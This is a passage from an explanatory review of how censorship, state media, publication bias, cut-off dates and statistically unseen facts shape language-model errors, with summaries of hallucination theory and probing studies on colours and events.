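A few publishers can also supply much of the text in such a language. Li and colleagues found that state and public media supplied 17.8% of all Uyghur pages in the companion corpus, 7.8% of Belarusian pages and 7.0% of Hausa pages. The shares for Russian and Chinese were only 1.0% and 0.2%, because those languages have so much other text. A high share does not necessarily indicate propaganda, since public broadcasters that Li and colleagues class as independent supplied nearly all the state and public media articles in Hausa and all those in Māori. But where one or two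 outlets write much of the available news, whatever their editors leave out may be missing altogether from the text in that language.

These counts do not show that models answer worse as a result. Other researchers have compared how well models recall facts about different countries, but those comparisons are correlational.

### Censorship and state media

A government can distort a corpus by suppressing some text and by flooding the web with other text. Researchers have found it easier to study the flooding because they can search for text that exists.

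In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training corpus, for passages from news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that named political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would leave most of them in the corpus.

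To test the effect, Waight and colleagues further trained Llama 2, an open model with little Chinese in its original training data, on state-scripted articles. After 6,400 articles, its answers to questions in Chinese about China's politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Ordinary Chinese web text had a weaker effect in the same direction. The experiment is direct evidence that state text can change a model's answers, although the commercial models' training may work differently.

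They also asked commercial models the same questions in two languages. Human judges rated GPT-3.5's answer to the Chinese version as more favourable to China's government 75% of the time, and found no such difference on questions about other subjects. Across 37 countries, models' answers in a country's own language tended to be more favourable to its government when the press there was less free. The pattern persisted in the newest models available at publication. It is consistent with an effect of training text, but languages also differ in other ways.

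None of these experiments removed critical text to test how a model's output would change. The older *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021) comes closer. It compares word embeddings trained on Baidu Baike, a censored Chinese encyclopaedia, with embeddings trained on Chinese Wikipedia, which censors do not edit but China regularly blocks. Word embeddings represent each word by numbers based on the words that appear near it. The two sets of embeddings linked different adjectives with democracy, freedom and historical events. The encyclopaedias also have different contributors, so censorship may not account for the whole difference.

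In chatbots, gaps in training text are hard to separate from rules that companies impose. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models from 2023 and 2025. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time, while the five American models refused at most 2.8% of the time. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

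A model filling a gap with a guess might give that answer, but Pan and Xu's evidence mostly supports a different explanation. If missing Chinese text were the main cause, the Chinese models should refuse much less often in English than in Chinese. They did refuse less often in English, but the difference between languages was far smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. Pan and Xu conclude that gaps in training text may contribute but cannot explain the whole pattern, and they suspect that companies restrict answers to comply with regulations.

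Censorship also gives developers a reason to filter. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes screening Russian text for state propaganda. It argues that Russian law suppresses dissent on subjects such as gay rights, so the surviving web pages present the state's view as if everyone shared it. Removing those pages makes the corpus less one-sided, but the views that Russians were afraid to write down are still missing.

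### Experiments that found nothing

Scientists often leave failed experiments unpublished, so the literature overstates how often research succeeds. Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, cites a comparison of psychology papers in which 96% of 152 standard papers reported a positive result, compared with 44% of 71 Registered Reports. Journals agree to publish Registered Reports before anyone knows the outcome.

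The formula for the bananas also applies here. If both kinds of paper tested equally promising ideas, positive results would have to be about 30 times as likely as null results to be published for the share of positive results to rise from 44% to 96%. The true ratio may be lower, because researchers may choose Registered Reports for riskier ideas and can also turn a null result into a positive one by trying several analyses.

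*Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) defines a "null result gap" as the share of published hypotheses that the literature presents as successful, minus the share that are true or replicate. For psychology, Chauhan uses 92% and 36%, a gap of 56 percentage points. The rough estimates for drug discovery and cancer biology are 60 and 35 points. The measure combines omissions, which are null results that were never published, with published findings that fail to replicate. Those findings may be false, in which case "garbage in, garbage out" describes the problem well.

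Neither Lee nor Chauhan tested whether models overestimate the chance that an experiment will succeed. Lee proposes asking models to predict the outcomes of completed clinical trials from their initial plans. The nearest evidence comes from chemistry. Lee reports that Toniato and colleagues improved a language model's predictions by including failed reactions in its training.

### Events after the cut-off

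Every corpus stops at some date, and a model cannot learn about later events from it. The English pages of FineWeb run to mid-2025, but those in other languages stop in mid-2024. A model trained on both would learn the news of that last year only from English pages.

Training text also covers events shortly before the cut-off less fully, because people go on writing about an event for years and the latest crawls contain only the first reports. Since 2023, more and more reputable news sites have also withheld their reports from crawlers. A model without web access may therefore name a minister who has since resigned, repeating sentences that were true when written.

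Web search can supply newer facts, but search results are selective too. Li and colleagues asked models about territorial disputes and gave them articles from a country's state media. The answers moved towards that country's claims, most strongly when the articles were in English and aimed at foreign readers.

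## Theory: how missing facts lead to errors even when every training sentence is true

A model could avoid errors from gaps in its corpus by stating only facts found there. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, give a mathematical reason why base models don't do this. They prove that even if every sentence in the corpus is true, a model that predicts the text well should still make false statements, at a rate that can be estimated from the corpus. Their proof starts from the old statistical problem of estimating what a sample has missed.

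### Estimating what a sample has missed

Suppose a naturalist nets 100 butterflies, and 15 of them are the only ones of their species in the net. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next butterfly will belong to a species not yet caught is 15%, the share of the catch that belongs to species caught exactly once. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's.

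A short calculation shows why it works. Suppose a species makes up a share *p* of all butterflies, and the naturalist catches *N* of them. The chance that this species is missing from the catch but is the next one caught is *p*(1 − *p*)ᴺ. On average, the species adds *p*(1 − *p*)ᴺ⁻¹ to the share of the catch made up of species seen exactly once. These amounts differ by a factor of 1 − *p*, which is close to 1 for rare species, and common species add almost nothing to either total. Summed over all species, the average difference is at most 1/*N* no matter how many species exist, so the naturalist does not need to know that number.

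In statistics, the missing mass is the probability that a new draw will be something absent from the sample. Kalai and Vempala estimate the missing mass of facts using the monofact rate, the share of factual statements in the training data whose fact appears only once. With a million statements, the monofact rate has a 99% chance of being within one percentage point of the missing mass. With 1,000 statements, the 99% margin widens to 23 points, although the typical error is much smaller.

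### From unseen facts to false statements

The proof concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from the rest of the text. In one of Kalai and Vempala's examples, a sentence reports that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. A language model in a phone keyboard should suggest "sandwich" after "tuna". But if the same model composes such sentences by itself, most of them will be false, because far more combinations of people, meals and places are false than true.

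Kalai and Vempala simplify the problem by assuming that each training document is drawn independently from a fixed body of possible text and contains at most one arbitrary fact, which is always true. They also assume that nothing in the training documents makes one unseen statement more likely to be true than another.

Kalai and Vempala's argument also relies on calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. For a language model, Kalai and Vempala group together the statements that the model generates with the same probability. The model is calibrated if that probability equals the group's average probability in the body of text from which the training sample came, so calibration is measured against what people write, not directly against the world. Pretraining pushes a model towards calibration because the training penalty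 is smaller when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in that text.

The argument then has three steps:

1. If the monofact rate is 20%, about 20% of the factual statements in fresh text from the same sources would express facts absent from the corpus.
2. A calibrated model must therefore give about 20% of its probability to statements absent from the corpus.
3. The model cannot tell which of those statements are true, and the false ones far outnumber the true ones, so nearly all of that 20% goes to false statements.

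The simplest version of the result holds with at least 99% probability:

hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible false statements) − 7/√*n*.

Here *n* is the number of training documents, and miscalibration measures the model's distance from perfect calibration. The third term is tiny when there are vastly more ways to be wrong than right, and the last term shrinks as *n* grows.

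Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them give a person's birthday that appears nowhere else in the corpus. The monofact rate is then 20%. When a calibrated base model generates birthday statements, about 20% of them should be about people whose birthdays were not in the corpus. The model would guess the right date for these people about once in 365 attempts, so about 20% of its birthday statements should be false.

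That figure is an estimate, and the formal guarantee is weaker. Each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one, so the third term in the formula is 300/364, or 0.82. This exceeds the monofact rate, so the formula gives no guarantee for birthdays at 99% confidence. It works better for sentences like the one about the sandwich, because they have very many false versions. A later theorem provides a guarantee for birthdays, at least in large corpora.

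No general lower bound on the rate of false statements could be much higher than the monofact rate. Kalai and Vempala describe a crude model that memorises the corpus, usually repeats facts from it, and otherwise picks an unseen statement at random. If it picks unseen statements at the monofact rate, it is almost perfectly calibrated and makes false statements no more often than that.

### What it costs to avoid false statements

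Kalai and Vempala stress that their result does not make hallucination inevitable. A model that only repeated sentences from its corpus would never make a false statement, but it would be badly calibrated because it would assign no probability to the new facts in fresh text. Kalai and colleagues (2025) give another example of a system that avoids hallucination, a program that answers what it can from a database and a calculator and otherwise says it does not know. The bound applies to base models and describes a conflict between predicting text well and avoiding falsehoods. Developers can trade some calibration for accuracy in post-training, although scoring that rewards guesses works against this.

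Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, study a simpler quantity than calibration, the probability that a model gives to statements absent from its training data, which they call innovation. If every training statement is true, a model can make a false statement only by producing a new one. Das and Srivastava prove that a model that produces new statements without any means of checking them will, with high probability, produce false ones. Giving up calibration therefore helps only if the model also stops making new claims about arbitrary facts.

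Under its weakest assumptions, Kalai and Vempala's bound becomes less informative as the corpus grows, which left open the possibility that a large enough corpus would eliminate the errors. Das and Srivastava derive bounds that depend on the rate of innovation and not on the size of the corpus. More data can still help by leaving fewer facts unseen, but it does not make a model's guesses about the remaining ones more reliable.

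According to *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026), one attraction of the original bound is that it lets researchers estimate a well-calibrated model's hallucination rate from simple statistics of its training data. Experiments by Miao and Kearns largely support the predicted relationship.

### Generating text and judging it

The monofact argument covers only arbitrary facts. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) gives a more general proof, which relates the errors a model makes when generating text to the errors it would make when judging whether other text is valid. The proof shows that generating valid text is, in a precise sense, at least as hard as recognising it.

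The argument starts with a set of plausible texts, each either valid or an error. A judge takes a test in which half the texts come from the training distribution, which contains only valid text, and half are errors picked at random. The judge must decide whether each text is valid.

Any language model can take this test. If |*E*| is the number of possible errors, the model accepts a text as valid when it gives the text a probability above 1/|*E*|, and otherwise rejects it. Theorem 1 then relates the two error rates:

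err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*.

The terms mean the following:

- *err* is the probability that the model generates an error.
- *err_iiv* is the share of the test that the model misjudges, where "iiv" stands for "is it valid".
- |*V*|/|*E*| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors. It is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right.
- *δ* is a measure of miscalibration. It compares the total probability that the model gives to the texts it accepts with the total probability of the same texts in the training distribution.

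The factor of 2 comes from the design of the test. Each error makes up 1/(2|*E*|) of the test, but the model wrongly accepts an error only if its probability of generating that error is above 1/|*E*|, which is more than twice the error's share of the test.

Now suppose the model wrongly rejects valid texts that make up 10% of the test. Since valid texts are only half of the test, the rejected ones make up 20% of the training distribution. A calibrated model must then assign about 20% of its probability to texts it rejects. The valid texts among them receive at most 1/|*E*| each, which adds up to very little, so the rest must go to errors.

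To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose people write equally often about each of 1,000 people, but the corpus happens to omit 200 of their birthdays. The model has memorised the other 800 and spreads its guesses evenly over 365 dates for the missing 200. There are 364,000 possible false statements, so the threshold is 1/364,000. The model gives each guessed date a probability of 1/365,000, just below the threshold, so it rejects the 200 true statements it never saw, which make up 10% of the test. The theorem gives an error rate of at least 20% minus 1/364, or 19.7%. The actual rate is 19.9%.

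The theorem holds for any model, but it gives a useful lower limit only if *δ* is small. Kalai and colleagues explain why pretraining should keep it small. If the model gave too much or too little total probability to the texts it accepts, multiplying those probabilities by a constant and rescaling the rest would reduce the training penalty. Training that minimizes this penalty should find such a simple improvement. A small *δ* is a modest requirement, since even a model that gave every text the same probability would meet it.

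### Why models learn spelling but not birthdays

A program acting as the judge can learn spelling from examples. The same words recur often, so after enough correct text it can reject "Greatings. How kan eye help?" without having seen that sentence before. It will score well on the test, so the theorem gives no reason to expect many spelling mistakes in generated text.

Knowing a thousand people's birthdays does not help a model predict the next person's. The proof in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) makes this precise by treating the dates missing from the corpus as if they were drawn at random after training. This is valid because training does not depend on those dates, and it means that no model, whatever its design, could do better than guess them.

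Kalai and Vempala use the term "systematic facts" for facts that follow a rule, such as the inequality 572 < 120523, as opposed to arbitrary facts. "Systematic" has a different meaning here than in "systematic gap". A model can get an inequality right even if nobody has ever written it down, by learning the rule from other inequalities. A systematic gap may therefore do little harm if the missing facts follow a rule that the model can learn from the rest of the text, but a model cannot recover arbitrary facts this way.

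Errors can also arise when a model is badly suited to a task. Kalai and colleagues describe older trigram models, which predict each word from only the two before it. Such a model cannot correctly complete both "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", because it uses only "out of" to predict the next word in both. If the choice is between "her mind" and "his mind", it will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it trains on. Similarly, current models have trouble counting letters because they process tokens rather than letters.

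For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues extend the monofact result to questions and to abstention. They call a question a singleton if the training data answers it exactly once, and define the singleton rate *sr* as the number of singletons divided by the number *N* of training examples. With at least 99% probability,

err ≥ *sr* − 2/|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*,

where |*E*| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. For birthdays the second term is 2/364, about half a percentage point, in place of the 82 points in the earlier formula.

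The third term is large when the corpus is small. With only 1,000 examples it is greater than 1, so the theorem sets no minimum error rate. If the singleton rate is 20% and the model is perfectly calibrated, the minimum is about 8% with a million examples and 18% with 100 million. The 20% estimate is reasonable for a large corpus, but it is not a strict minimum for a small one.

Adding admissions of ignorance to the corpus does not remove the problem. Suppose people answer a certain kind of question 70% of the time and otherwise write that they do not know. A calibrated model can match those proportions on a question it has never seen, but it still has to guess each time it answers.

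The theorem gives no lower limit above zero on the error rate for facts that appear many times. Kalai and colleagues use the example of country capitals, which nearly always appear repeatedly in training text and which models rarely get wrong.

### When nobody writes about half of the population

All of these bounds assume that the corpus is a random sample from the same distribution the model is later tested on. Likewise, the naturalist's estimate applies only to the meadow the butterflies came from, not to the forest next to it.

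Kalai and Vempala treat a statement as a fact only if it could appear in the body of text from which the training data is sampled. Das and Srivastava give the example of a model trained on a sample of Wikipedia. Every statement in Wikipedia then counts as a fact, and any other statement counts as a hallucination, even if it is true. Kalai and Vempala note that they could add notation to distinguish what is true from what appears in the text. Even then, the missing mass would count only facts that somebody might write down.

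An example with invented numbers shows why this matters for systematic gaps. A town has 1,000 people. In one version, writers are equally likely to mention anyone's birthday. In the other, they mention the birthdays of 500 people equally often and never mention those of the other 500. The table shows the expected results for a small corpus and a larger one.

| Who gets written about | Birthday statements | Monofact rate | People whose birthday is missing |
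|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 700 | 50% | about 500 |
| Everyone | 10,000 | almost 0% | almost none |
| Half the town | 700 | 25% | about 620 |
| Half the town | 10,000 | almost 0% | 500 |

Suppose writers record birthdays in a town of 1,000 people. If they could write about anyone, the missing birthdays are random, and the monofact rate (the share of statements whose birthday appears only once) falls as more birthdays are recorded. If they ignore half the town, the rate still falls almost to zero, but 500 birthdays remain missing. The Good–Turing estimate is correct in both cases because it measures how likely the same writers' next statement is to give a new birthday, not how many of the town's birthdays nobody records.

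Suppose users ask about everybody in the town equally often. If the model guesses whenever it lacks the answer, it will give wrong answers for 499 of every 1,000 people. If it instead says that it does not know, it will make no false statements. The monofact rate can be almost zero in both cases, so a low rate is not evidence that a model will answer correctly about people whom writers ignore.

Theorem 1 holds for any distribution of valid text, but it does not solve this problem, because pretraining gives no reason to expect a model to be calibrated on the users' questions. The training penalty depends only on the corpus. If the model were calibrated on those questions and their correct answers, the theorem would show that it must be wrong about nearly half the town. A model that said it didn't know about the ignored half would have a large *δ* and no errors. Whether a model guesses depends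 on how it generalises from the questions it has seen.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that it is unrealistic to assume that training examples and users' questions come from the same distribution, and they expect higher error rates when the assumption fails. Their 2025 version lists distribution shift, a difference between training text and later questions, as a separate cause of errors, alongside "garbage in, garbage out", but proves no bound for either.

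The theory also does not cover misjudged frequencies or unstated conditions. Kalai and colleagues point out that a perfect predictor of error-free text would generate no falsehoods. But such a predictor would still generate more mentions of green bananas than yellow ones, and its advice on boiling eggs would rarely include altitude.

Some of the other assumptions matter less, or could change the result in either direction. Real documents contain several facts, and facts overlap. Kalai and Vempala accept that these complications might lower the minimum rate of hallucination. Regular habits would also lower it, since a model could learn that someone eats the same lunch every day.

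Deduplication can also raise the monofact rate, since a birthday from a widely copied obituary may remain in only one document. A large corpus does not guarantee a low rate either. Kalai and Vempala note that in many collections with a few very common items and many rare ones, the share of items seen exactly once stays roughly constant as the collection grows.

### Whether enough data could remove the errors

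Some theorists argue that no amount of data could eliminate hallucination. Mohsin and colleagues argue this using a technique called diagonalisation. They list all possible models and all possible questions, then define the correct answer to question 1 as something other than what model 1 replies, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than what model 2 replies, and so on. Every model on the list is then wrong about at least one question. In a longer version of the proof, every model is wrong about infinitely many questions.

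The proof of this result constructs the correct answers so that the models get them wrong, which means it doesn't estimate how often a model will be wrong about birthdays or bananas. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, show that infinitely many questions can still have a tiny total probability of being asked. For example, there are infinitely many possible questions longer than a million characters, but hardly anyone asks one.

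Suzuki and colleagues prove that, with enough training data of the right kind, a suitable method can bring the probability of hallucination as close to zero as desired. Their theorem needs no assumptions about grammar or about what the correct answers are. It does, however, make demands of the training sample:

- The training questions are independent draws from the same distribution as the questions on which the model is judged.
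- Every training answer is acceptable.
- Every question has at least one acceptable answer.
- The sample is large enough, and the required size can be enormous.

The proof uses a program that stores every question and answer in the sample. It returns the stored answer if it has one and an empty reply otherwise. Most of the probability belongs to questions below some length, and there are finitely many of those, so a large enough sample will contain nearly all the questions people are at all likely to ask.

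Suzuki and colleagues give a formula for a sufficient sample size, which grows exponentially with the length of the questions. With 26 letters and a space, and questions of up to 10 characters, one factor alone is 27¹¹, or about 5.6 quadrillion. That is more than 900 times the number of tokens in the final mixture for *Olmo 3*. They aim to show that diagonalisation cannot explain the errors people see in practice, which must come from the data or the training method. They do not suggest that practical models need that much data, since real language has patterns that a model can use.

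Suzuki and colleagues' theorem is compatible with Kalai and Vempala's because the two assume different sample sizes. Kalai and Vempala take a finite corpus in which some facts are still unseen, while Suzuki and colleagues let the corpus grow until almost every likely question has appeared. Suzuki and colleagues describe the earlier result as applying when the training distribution differs from the real one, but Kalai and Vempala assume that they are the same.

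Neither theorem covers the town where writers ignore half the residents. The memorising program would never receive those 500 birthdays, even from an infinite sample, so it would return an empty reply to half the users' questions. Suzuki and colleagues explicitly exclude cases where the training and test distributions differ, so their optimistic conclusion applies to random gaps but not to systematic ones.

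A separate line of theory concerns algorithms that see only valid examples from an unknown language and must generate new ones. According to Das and Srivastava, Kleinberg and Mullainathan showed in 2024 that such an algorithm can eventually produce only valid strings. But it may do so by producing a narrow range of them. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) finds that for some collections of languages, even accepting a narrow range does not help. For any positive error rate, the paper constructs a collection on which no algorithm can achieve a lower one.

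### Errors about facts that the corpus contains

The monofact theory also predicts too few errors in some areas. Scholars list their papers on personal websites and in CVs, and other papers cite them, so most references should appear many times in a corpus. The bound therefore gives no reason to expect invented references, yet these were among the best-known hallucinations of early chatbots. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited capacity may be responsible, because a model must store references along with everything else it learns.

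Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, develop this idea for an extreme case in which training is perfect, every fact is in the data, and any other statement counts as false. The model has a limited number of bits to store the facts. Given a statement, it must estimate the probability that the statement is one of these facts.

Guo and Li prove that when facts are rare among plausible statements, the best use of a model's limited memory under the usual logarithmic penalty is to give high confidence to all the true facts and to a fraction of the false statements. The model completely rejects the remaining false statements. Forgetting some facts or becoming uncertain about all of them would be a worse use of the same memory.

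A similar effect occurs in Bloom filters, compact data structures that record which items belong to a set. A Bloom filter never rejects a stored item but accepts some others by mistake. By Guo and Li's formula, each extra bit of memory per stored fact can at best halve the share of false statements that the filter accepts. If there are a million plausible falsehoods for every fact, even an ideal filter with 10 bits per fact would accept nearly a thousand falsehoods for each fact it stored.

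Guo and Li observed the predicted pattern in small models trained on random strings, and in larger pretrained models trained further on invented identification numbers and real book numbers (ISBNs). A confident false answer alone therefore does not show that a fact was missing from the training text. Their theory also supports giving models access to external sources, since a model that can look up a reference does not need to store it.

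## Probing studies: do models learn facts that people seldom state?

A model trained on biased text may still get unstated facts right by combining other clues. Researchers test this with probes, in which they give a model a fixed sentence and measure the probabilities it assigns to different completions. The method works on base models because it doesn't require the model to follow instructions or hold a conversation.

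For a colour probe, the sentence might be "Most bananas are [blank]." Older models such as BERT and RoBERTa learned by filling in blanks, so researchers can read the probability of each colour word directly. For models that predict text from left to right, such as OpenAI's GPT-2, researchers insert each colour in turn and multiply the probabilities of all the tokens in the sentence. They then ignore all words except the colours and rescale the colour probabilities to add up to 100%. If a model gives "green" 2%, "yellow" 1% and the other nine basic colours 1% between them, the rescaled probabilities are 50% for green, 25% for yellow and 25% for the other nine combined.

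Researchers can compare a model's answer about the color of bananas with people's judgments and with how often "green banana" appears in text. An answer closer to the text frequency than to the judgments suggests reporting bias.

Probes for general facts often include phrases such as "most" or "it is known that", so that the right completion for a probe about bananas, for example, depends on what bananas are generally like and not on which description of them is more common in text.

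### Breathing, dying and turning on a tap

In *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, Shwartz and Choi (2020) repeated several of Gordon and Van Durme's comparisons using BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 instead of word counts. They used American statistics to estimate how often people do various things, from blinking to committing murder. They compared these frequencies with the probabilities the models assigned to verbs in sentences such as "The person is [blank]."

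The models estimated the frequency of some common actions, including blinking and eating, better than word counts did, but they did worse on breathing and thinking. They overestimated the frequency of some rare events, such as dying, even more than the word counts did. Shwartz and Choi measured how far each set of estimates diverged from the actual proportions, with zero meaning a perfect match. The divergence was 2.94 for word counts, 3.08 for RoBERTa, and 3.77 for both BERT and GPT-2, so the models were less accurate overall than the counts.

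BERT's most likely completion of "The person is [blank]" was "killed", at 7.5%. Shwartz and Choi point out that BERT's training text included Wikipedia, which has many entries on dead historical figures. RoBERTa learned from web pages and overestimated newsworthy events such as murders and arrests. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by changing the training text. The probe is also harsh, because writers rarely have a reason to complete that sentence with "breathing", and a good predictor of text should therefore give the word a low probability. Shwartz and Choi acknowledge that the models' scores are not estimates of frequency, though researchers often use them as a stand-in for plausibility.

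They also had models continue short stories. After "The man turned on the faucet", one model wrote that water started running in a steady stream, while a version of GPT-2 wrote that the man's blood was sprayed everywhere. In a test with two possible causes or effects for each event, the best model chose correctly 61% of the time. Always choosing the more common answer would have scored 55%.

Shwartz and Choi also tried Gordon and Van Durme's idea of learning what is normal from sentences about unmet expectations. Using the models' scores for such sentences as extra evidence lowered accuracy for four of the five models. One model rated it plausible that a cook ran out of onions and yet, for some reason, the cook's eyes did not water. It had linked onions with watering eyes but was insensitive to the word "not".

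In *Probing Neural Language Models for Human Tacit Assumptions*, Weir, Poliak and Van Durme built prompts from people's answers in a psychological study. According to Shwartz and Choi's summary, BERT and RoBERTa did reasonably well overall, but were better at facts such as a bear being an animal than at facts about how things look, sound or feel, which people mention less often.

### Colours, shapes and sizes

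Paik and colleagues probed 14 text-only models for the colours of the 521 objects in their dataset, CoDa. They tried several wordings and counted only the best result for each object, which favoured the models. Even so, for objects with one typical colour, the best version of RoBERTa chose the right colour 43% of the time, GPT-2 40% and ALBERT 34%. Picking the colour that most often precedes the object's name in Google Books would have scored 44%.

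The models' rankings of the 11 colours were also closer to the text than to people's judgments. On average, they correlated at about 0.63 with the Google Books counts and between 0.40 and 0.43 with the human ratings. It is less clear whether the models made the bias in the text worse. By Paik and colleagues' measure, the average model amplified it by about 5% for objects with one typical colour, but the best version of RoBERTa reduced it, since its rankings correlated at 0.48 with the human ratings, compared with 0.42 for the Google Books counts.

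Zhang, Van Durme and colleagues (2022) extended the method to shape, material and size in *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models*. They took the correct answers from labels people gave to objects in photographs. With prompts such as "[object] has shape [blank]", the smaller version of BERT chose the most common shape only 6.7% of the time, less often than random guessing among the 12 shapes would. Zhang and colleagues suggest reporting bias as the cause, because Wikipedia mentions objects' shapes less often than their colours or materials.

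Another of their results weakens that explanation. They used a program to tune the prompt to produce as many correct answers as possible on a set of training examples. The tuned prompt is a list of numbers that need not correspond to real words. The table shows how often BERT gave the right answer for other objects.

| Property | Hand-written prompts | Tuned prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 11.7% | 47.4% |
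| Shape | 6.7% | 76.1% |
| Material | 30.0% | 45.2% |

Some of the gain may come from what the prompts learned from the examples, such as which shapes are most common. But since a new prompt can raise the score from 7% to 76%, the low score is poor evidence that the training text failed to teach the model about shapes.

Results for size also depended on wording. BERT scored 80% with prompts of the form "X is larger than Y", but only 67% with "X is smaller than Y". Here, tuning the prompts lowered both scores.

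Zhang and colleagues also trained a version of BERT from scratch on the text of picture captions, without the pictures. Its colour answers were closer to human ratings than those of ordinary BERT, which suggests that captions leave out less about colour than the encyclopaedias and books used to train ordinary BERT. Oscar, a model trained on both captions and pictures, gave answers that were closer still. Larger versions of the models did not consistently do better than smaller ones, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that better data mattered more than size.

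### Larger models and the colour of bananas

The models in these studies were small even for their time. Liu and colleagues repeated the colour test on much larger ones, including OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM. They used the prompt "It is known that most bananas have the color [blank]", replacing "bananas" with each object in turn. The table shows results for all 521 objects when five solved examples came before the question. Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model. The parameter counts for GPT-3 are estimates.

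| Source of answers | Parameters | Top colour correct | Correlation with people | Correlation with text counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Books counts | – | 36.3% | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| GPT-3, smallest | 350 million | 20.5% | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| GPT-3 | 1.3 billion | 28.8% | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 42.4% | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| GPT-3, largest | 175 billion | 63.1% | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 43.8% | 0.53 | 0.62 |
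| PaLM | 62 billion | 58.2% | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| PaLM, largest | 540 billion | 64.9% | 0.66 | 0.60 |

As GPT-3 grew from its smallest size to 6.7 billion parameters, its answers moved closer to both the text counts and people's judgments. Beyond that size, agreement with people's judgments kept rising, while agreement with the counts levelled off. For objects with one typical colour, the largest GPT-3 was right 82.3% of the time and the largest PaLM 80.8%, compared with 43.9% for the counts. Liu and colleagues looked at ten of PaLM's errors on these objects and found only one clear mistake, a claim that picnic baskets are red. The others seemed to come from ambiguous questions or from how the dataset was made.

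These results show that biased text does not always lead to biased answers, but the largest PaLM model's rankings still seem to lean towards what people write, perhaps mostly among the less typical colours. The rankings correlated with the text counts at 0.60, whereas a model that reproduced the human ratings exactly would correlate with the counts at only 0.44.

Without examples in the prompt, the largest PaLM was right for only 42.6% of the objects, and a single example raised this to 63.9%. The comparison with smaller models, if anything, favored the smaller ones, because the scores for BERT-like models came from Paik and colleagues, who had used the best of several prompts for each object. Some of these models fell to chance when Liu and colleagues tested them with their own procedure.

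Liu and colleagues note that their counts come from Google Books, not the models' training text, though they doubt that the difference is big enough to explain scores above 80%. They also note that the counts include only colour words next to the object's name, so they could miss longer passages that describe the typical colour. Larger models may be better at memorising such passages, in which case they would be recalling stated facts rather than inferring unstated ones. Liu and colleagues also suggest that larger models may learn how writers use words such as "most", which may seldom appear with unusual colours. The probe cannot distinguish between these explanations.

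### Likely, unlikely and impossible events

Colours are a narrow test of general knowledge. *Event knowledge in large language models* tests knowledge of simple events with pairs of sentences that differ only in who does what, or in a single word. A model passes if it gives the more plausible sentence a higher probability. The researchers tested five base models, from BERT to the 30-billion-parameter MPT, released in 2023, and compared the results with people's plausibility ratings.

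| Comparison | Example | Models correct | People correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible or impossible | The teacher bought the laptop / The laptop bought the teacher | 93–98% | 100% |
| Likely or unlikely, person and thing | The actor won the award / The actor won the battle | 86–93% | 99% |
| Likely or unlikely, two living beings | The nanny tutored the boy / The boy tutored the nanny | 74–84% | 95% |

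The models nearly always recognised impossible events but had more trouble with unlikely ones. Larger models did better on unlikely events, though even MPT did not close the gap. People also gave less decisive ratings to sentences about two living beings, which partly explains why these were harder for the models. But the models also failed on pairs that people found easy. For example, most models gave a higher probability to a child scolding a principal than to the reverse.

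The paper proposes reporting bias as one explanation. Unlikely events may appear in text about as often as likely ones, while impossible events hardly appear at all, which makes them easy to recognise.

The paper also suggests an explanation that does not require reporting bias. Verbs restrict the kinds of nouns that can go with them. For example, only people or organisations normally buy things, and a model can learn this from almost any sentence about buying. No such rule prevents a boy from tutoring a nanny, so the model needs to know more about the world.

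The researchers also scored the sentences with a simple method based on how often each noun appears in text as the subject or object of each verb. The method did no better than chance on the pairs with two living beings. This could be because text overrepresents unusual events, or because few texts mention nannies and tutoring together.

The probability a language model gives a sentence depends partly on how common its words are, so it is an imperfect measure of plausibility. "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The instructor purchased the computer" mean nearly the same thing, and people's plausibility ratings for such pairs had a correlation of 0.90. The models' scores for the same pairs had correlations of only 0.27 to 0.56.

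Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, took advantage of this weakness in a harder test of 35 base models, including models from the Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen families. Their English test had 154 sets of sentences like this one, which begins "The cure for the disease was discovered by the" and has five possible endings:

- "doctor" is typical;
- "patient" is unusual but fits the topic;
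- "guest" is unusual and does not fit the topic;
- "medication" is impossible but fits the topic;
- "stamp" is impossible and does not fit the topic.

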